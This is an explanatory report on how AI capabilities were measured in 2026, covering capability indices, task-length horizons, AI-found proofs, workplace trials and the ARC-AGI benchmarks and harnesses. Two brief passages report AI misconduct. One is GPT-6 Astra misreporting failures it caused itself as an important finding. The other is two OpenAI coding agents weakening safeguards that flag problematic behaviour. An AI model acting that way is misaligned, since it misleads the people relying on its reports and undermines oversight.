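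Training models only to predict text left large gaps in their abilities. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but only about 9% of five-digit ones. Long sums are rarer in text than short ones. GPT-3 also had to produce the first digit of the answer before working out what to carry from the other columns.

### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools

Developers next train the model on good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This teaches it to answer a question instead of, for example, continuing with more questions. They also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple method then makes the two correct attempts more likely,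 with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody has to supply a solution, so the model can learn methods that were not in its training text.

Current models also reason in writing before they answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that answers at once can do little calculation on a long problem. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can build on them, check them and try another approach. To add 48,617 and 35,948, it can start with the last digits, write 5, carry 1 and move left. More time can produce a better result, as with AlphaZero's tree search, but the language model's own output determines what it explores.

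A harness turns the model into an agent by running the commands the model writes and returning the output as its next observation. The harness can also save notes to a file and return them later, which gives the model a memory beyond the text it can take in at once. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and building and testing websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

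These additions let one model play games that its developers did not build it for. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Players have written a great deal about the game, so much of its strategy may already have been in the models' training data. In July 2026, language models were still far weaker than AlphaZero at chess.

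### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best fit all the known results, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

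A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose two models have capabilities of 174 and 169, and *a* is 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165, they should score about 71% and 60%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, both should score about 98%, so the easier benchmark hardly distinguishes them. Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

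Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is about four months of progress at that rate. Small differences in score can be uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

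A single number can also hide differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores from before Epoch updated its method in November:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering.

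The ECI covers a range of tasks, but only those that somebody has made into a benchmark. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, whereas the ECI depends on which abilities researchers have found interesting and easy to score. Neither the ECI nor GDPx measures how much data or practice a model needed to reach its score.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It gives models tasks that people have also done, mostly in software, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the time people take on tasks for which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

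Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person one hour and 50% of those that take eight. Its time horizon is eight hours, although it may finish such tasks much faster than a person. On the same curve, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person a little over two hours. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the two-hour figure.

METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate it grows eightfold in a year. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting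 harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is that testing month-long tasks requires people who will spend months doing them.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon of a model estimated at ten hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's analysis leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%.

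The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

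### The proofs of autumn 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have answered questions that specialists had been unable to answer for years. OpenAI released results from an internal model on October 6. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, describes a batch of hundreds of manuscripts. Many of them included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

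Later that month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set each of *n* variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations. The hypothesis was that even the best method must take exponential time, meaning that each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor above 1. The running time of the new algorithms grows more slowly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. People had posed the problem, and Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

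OpenAI's system also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The proof builds on earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, who formed the committee of outside experts that accepted the result, said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited that work. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that OpenAI chose the experts and that they affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

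In November a research system from PSI, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the system had the proof by its third day of work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists among the year's results a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, and OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

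These results put AI at or above the level of leading researchers on some very hard problems. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. People also chose most of these problems long before the systems existed.

### Research tasks and office work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. In October, the agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the increase could be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

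Success also depends on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models and delivers them to users.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in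 February, according to an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Every output would have been rejected or needed revision.

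The failures were often errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

A new round in November tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. A record benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace someone in a job made up of similar-looking tasks. The test is narrow, since it covers one small research organisation. It also leaves out at least one task that AI can already do, basic chart-making,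 which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

### Running a business and other long work

Most benchmarks give an agent minutes or a few hours to finish a task. Running a business involves setting prices, dealing with customers and suppliers, and handling the effects of earlier mistakes for months. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, gave discounts when customers persuaded it to, and lost money.

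Models have improved greatly since then, but there is still little evidence about long unsupervised work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and carry out original academic research, among other things. Mollick was impressed, but a few projects chosen by one expert user can't show how often such a business would fail or how it would do after a year.

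OpenAI's agents already work for long periods. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, often with several agents running at once. This figure measures activity rather than useful output. People still need to supervise the agents. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

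### Automatic checking

AI models have long been jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that their weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

The best-supported explanation is that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs rewards, and a program can check a proof or test code in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR's update fits this explanation. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks,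 but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

How easily a task can be checked does not fully explain where these systems do well. Code that runs and delivers models can largely be tested automatically, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving such code. Software engineering in general is also easy to check, but GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at it in the GDPx tests while leading overall. Differences in what each developer trains its models to do probably matter too. Benchmarks are also easier to build for checkable tasks, so researchers are more likely to notice progress there.

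### Learning after training

After a year in a job, an employee knows what the manager likes and which shortcuts cause trouble. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns about a particular workplace has to fit into its prompt or notes. This could explain why models do worse when they have to learn a house style or an unwritten standard, as Fable 5.1 did with Epoch's graphics.

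The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Epoch's designers had worked with the style for longer than Fable 5.1 had, but the model might also have failed because it has poor visual judgement. A better test would give the same model the same kind of work with and without months of notes, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. The Epoch and OpenAI figures don't include such a comparison.

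### Long tasks and long contexts

Errors can build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. It may also lose track of an early instruction or result as its context grows. GPT-5.6 Sol had this kind of trouble in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model usually worked out how a game functioned but could not combine what it had learned into a long plan. A newer model overcame most of these difficulties within months.

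OpenAI's figures suggest that task length matters less than it would if agents had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour. In that case, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would mean about 21% on six-hour tasks, but the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. The agents may be able to correct many of their mistakes, or researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect the agents to succeed. Fithian's finding that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones also suggests that length is a poor measure of difficulty, at least for short tasks.

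The proofs of autumn 2026 also required long chains of reasoning, but a system that can check each step can discard a mistake before building on it. Long tasks may therefore be hardest where steps are difficult to check automatically, as in running a business.

### Physical skills

Mollick's working definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and METR's software tasks and Epoch's office tasks are also confined to computer work. None of these results shows whether a model could control a robot well enough to nurse a patient or repair a boiler.

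The usual explanation for weak physical skills is a lack of suitable training data. Text describes what people do with their hands but includes almost nothing about the forces and small corrections involved. A robot also can't practise as quickly or cheaply as a program playing Go, and it can break things. SIMA 2 supports part of this explanation. Its Gemini model failed at nearly all the game tasks before the extra training, so broad knowledge of text did not give it control of a body even in a simulation. But newer models are much better at operating computers, and skill with a keyboard and mouse is only indirect evidence about robots.

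## How well can AI systems learn tasks they have never seen?

A high benchmark score does not show whether a model learned the task during training or worked it out during the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI researchers had long overlooked this difference and so had measured skill when they meant to measure intelligence. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar puzzles and games.

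### How developers can buy skill

Developers can make a system skilful without making it good at learning. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or supply a vast amount of practice, as AlphaZero's designers did. Chollet writes that enough of either can produce any level of skill. Test results then reveal little about how the system would cope with something new, because its developers have already prepared it for nearly everything in the test.

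Chess works fairly well as a test of intelligence in people, which made it look like a good test for machines too. People have to learn the game, and the abilities they use to learn it also help them learn other things. A machine can play just as well using methods that don't help with any other task. Some AI researchers complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine masters a task that was supposed to need intelligence. Chollet replies that these researchers are confusing a chess program with the intelligence of the people who created it. He concludes that skill at a task never shows that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

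He does not object to measuring performance on a task when that task is all anyone wants from a system. A weather service can judge a forecasting model by its forecasts. That approach fails for a household robot or a personal assistant, which will meet situations its makers did not plan for.

### A formula for skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a set of tasks, which he calls the scope. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

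intelligence = average over the scope of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the skill level the system must reach, and ω is a weight for how much the task matters. The sum runs over the curricula, or courses of training, that would bring the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of each curriculum. The fraction divides the generalisation difficulty (GD) by the sum of the system's priors (P) and experience (E). Chollet expresses all three as shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

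The generalisation difficulty is the share of that program still to be found, given the system's initial knowledge and the best solution to the training problems. If the program is 1,000 bits long and these supply 600 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. If the test only repeated the training problems, the difficulty would be 0 and the system would get no credit for passing.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training, including any it fails to absorb, so a repeated lesson can count each time. Two learners might both start with 100 of the 1,000 bits, so P is 0.1. The quicker one masters the task from 300 bits of lessons, so its E is 0.3 and its fraction is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The slower one absorbs nothing until it has had the same lessons five times, so its E is 1.5 and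 its fraction is 0.4 / (0.1 + 1.5), or 0.25.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases Chollet's formula as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. But the formula includes neither time nor computing power. Chollet treats efficiency in time, energy and computation separately.

### Comparison with universal intelligence

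Legg and Hutter's formula favours an agent that starts with the right answers, because it loses no reward while learning. Under Chollet's formula, a program with the complete solution built in has a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs. Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out anything that happened before the agent entered the environment, whereas Chollet's would lower MuZero's score for its 20 billion frames of practice at each Atari game.

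Chollet wants to measure human-like general intelligence, so he includes only tasks that matter to people, not every possible environment. Someone has to choose those tasks and their weights. This avoids giving most of the weight to trivially simple environments, but it relies on human judgement where Legg and Hutter had hoped to use mathematics. Chollet's formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so like theirs it can't be computed exactly and depends on the reference machine.

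*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who learns new skills slowly may still handle an emergency that a quick student could not, and most people would call part of that ability intelligence. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system today mostly needs to know how skilled it is, while Chollet's measure matters more for predicting how the system will perform when its tasks change.

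### Three versions of ARC

Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet designed a test that keeps some of its parts roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a closed outline has an inside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. In a typical puzzle, each input shows green outlines on a black background, and each output shows the same outlines with the enclosed cells turned yellow. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

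Every task has its own rule, so memorising answers does not help. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the top score reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network on each task's examples before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason in writing before they answer, were then the first language models to make a large advance. Models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, which supports Chollet's view that more training text alone does not teach a model to handle new problems. By November the best reasoning models scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's results table.

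ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. For example, a key in one corner might give a colour for each number of holes. The test taker then has to count the holes in each shape, look up the colour and repaint the shape. People need about five minutes per task. In the 2025 competition, the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026.

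ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win. In a game called ls20, the player moves through a maze, and stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen. The player has to notice the change and work out how it relates to finishing the level. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

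None of these tests measures everything in Chollet's formula. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 give every test taker the same few examples and count correct answers, so they hold experience of each task constant and measure skill. ARC-AGI-3 also measures experience, by counting the player's actions. No version measures priors. A language model brings an unknown amount of relevant knowledge from its training, and the designers can only try to make that knowledge useless. The designers also use rules of thumb for novelty instead of calculating generalisation difficulty. Under one rule, a rough version of Kolmogorov complexity, two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The scope is also narrow, since all the tasks use coloured grids.

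### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score for a level is the squared ratio of the baseline to its own number of actions, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a game of five levels.

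Suppose a system finishes the first four levels of such a game but not the fifth:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4.03 |

The weights add up to 15, so the system scores 4.03 / 15, or about 27%, for the game. If it had also finished the last level in 50 actions, it would have scored 60%. The overall result is the average score over all the games.

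The squared penalty is meant to lower the scores of players that succeed by trying everything. The winning entry in a 2025 trial contest scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried as many of them as it could.

A score of 100% does not represent an average person. The Foundation says people can solve all the games, but a game qualified even if only two of its ten testers finished it. The baseline also leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

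Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience it needs, not how much computation.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. When the test was released, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

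The improvement began in July and was very rapid. From September on, models have two scores because the Foundation began testing them with two harnesses. All scores below are for hidden games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Higher score with other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
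| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the Foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize's table lists only the higher scores and does not identify the harness. For the OpenAI and Google models, these higher scores match those from what the Foundation calls a provider adapter, a harness that uses the model maker's memory features. The same is probably true of Fable 5.2.

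ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

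Astra made up a shorthand for its notes in each game. In one game, "retract10 to2" recorded a step in a plan to shorten a coloured mechanism. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols. The Foundation does not compare results from this test with people's, because its human testers had no such tools.

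Astra was still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid its testers about $13 per game, not counting bonuses.

### What the two harnesses preserve

A language model retains nothing between moves unless the harness passes it on. In July, OpenAI examined the standard harness to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each.

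OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output shrank to a sixth of the length. The provider adapter in the September tests gave GPT-6 Astra the same two features. These are some of its scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

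| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra hardly needed to reason at length before each move. In the standard harness, it did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply instead, which the standard harness keeps.

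Memory may not have been the only problem in the earlier tests. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that models struggled to see the games because the harness sends each screen as a grid of numbers. On the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without success when it received the numbers, but needed 12 to 24 when it received a picture. This was a single trial on one level. The Foundation had already found that a model could play well from the numbers with the right harness. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% without changing the input format.

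### Which score describes the model?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair comparison because every model gets the same minimal interface and must choose for itself what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. With the adapter, OpenAI's software does part of the work and preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read.

The Foundation also has good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and plan with it. By their own measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness and 13.3% with the standard one. They reran the low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better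 result. A harness that includes instructions for investigating a game contains some of its designers' intelligence, and the benefit may not carry over to other games. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

OpenAI's settings differ because they contain no advice about games. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and the result would not be a good measure of how well that person learns. Chollet largely accepted this argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He grants that this makes companies harder to compare, but finds it acceptable if testers report the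 settings and the cost.

The adapter score is the better guide to how efficiently GPT-6.2 Astra learns these games, since remembering one's own reasoning is part of learning. The standard score is a useful but narrower measure of how well a model manages with only its visible notes. The choice of score also affects the ranking, because Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and Astra leads with other settings.

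Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But the title overstates the harness's effect. Similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, even on the easier public games, so the newer model probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. Even Astra's standard score of 62.7% on the hidden games is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the public ones.

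### Training on similar games

A hidden test set prevents a developer from training a model on the exact games in the test. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and mostly work differently. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps half of the hidden games for its competition, in which programs run without internet access. It uses the other half to test commercial models. Those games pass through the companies' computers, so there is a small risk of leaks.

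Hiding the games does not stop developers from training on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. With millions of such puzzles, the model may have practised something close to almost every puzzle in the test. In Chollet's terms, this raises the model's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, but the reported score does not account for either change.

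The Foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. In one test it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, without saying which was which. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. Its training data clearly included ARC material, although this does not show that the data included the answers.

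Specialised systems can also do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score in the 2025 competition. A network that small can't hold a conversation or write useful software, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is no evidence of general capability.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much GPT-6 Astra practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games are varied enough that such practice is unlikely to explain the whole score, but it could explain part of it. On work less like a puzzle, Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Being able to learn small games with exact rules quickly does not seem to make a system able to meet an organisation's unwritten standards.

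### The 2026 competition

Competition entries face stricter conditions than commercial models. They must run offline on limited hardware, and teams must publish their programs to win a prize. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same winning score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but the track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

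ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose quickly here. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first interim prize to Tufa Labs for the best entry up to the end of June. The entry was a small language model that played by writing and running Python code, and Banwait gives its score as 1.21.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which learns a game by trying a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any reusable code in files that it can consult later. The network itself does not change during a game. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements rather than any single method.

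These results show that a program can score highly without the games leaking through the companies' computers, because the competition programs could not send the games to anyone. The results are weaker evidence about general learning, because the teams knew they were building players for ARC-AGI-3, and one of Frieder's final entries used a network with extra reinforcement learning. Some of the programs' efficiency therefore came from their designers, as with Chollet's chess program.

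### What the Foundation concludes, and ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the Foundation had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard in response to the result.

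Each game in the set has a definite goal and fixed rules that always work the same way, and people finish most of the games in a few minutes. Real work often involves chance, vague or changing goals, and knowledge that takes months to build up. A system could therefore learn every game efficiently and still be slow to learn a trade.

The Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. In September, the Foundation was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Invention will be harder to score than a game, because a good new idea may be one that the test's designers did not think of, and there may be no human baseline to compare it with.

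## Can human abilities serve as the yardstick for machines?

ARC-AGI compares machines with people on one kind of task, learning small puzzles and games. Other researchers compare them across the whole range of mental abilities. People are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and psychologists have tested them for more than a century. Three frameworks make this broader comparison. One produces a grade, another a percentage, and the newest a profile with no overall score.

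### A grade for performance and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort AI systems into a grid. Its rows are levels of performance. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. These are some of the original placements:

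| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

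The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison for English writing covers only people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so the overall grade was Emerging AGI.

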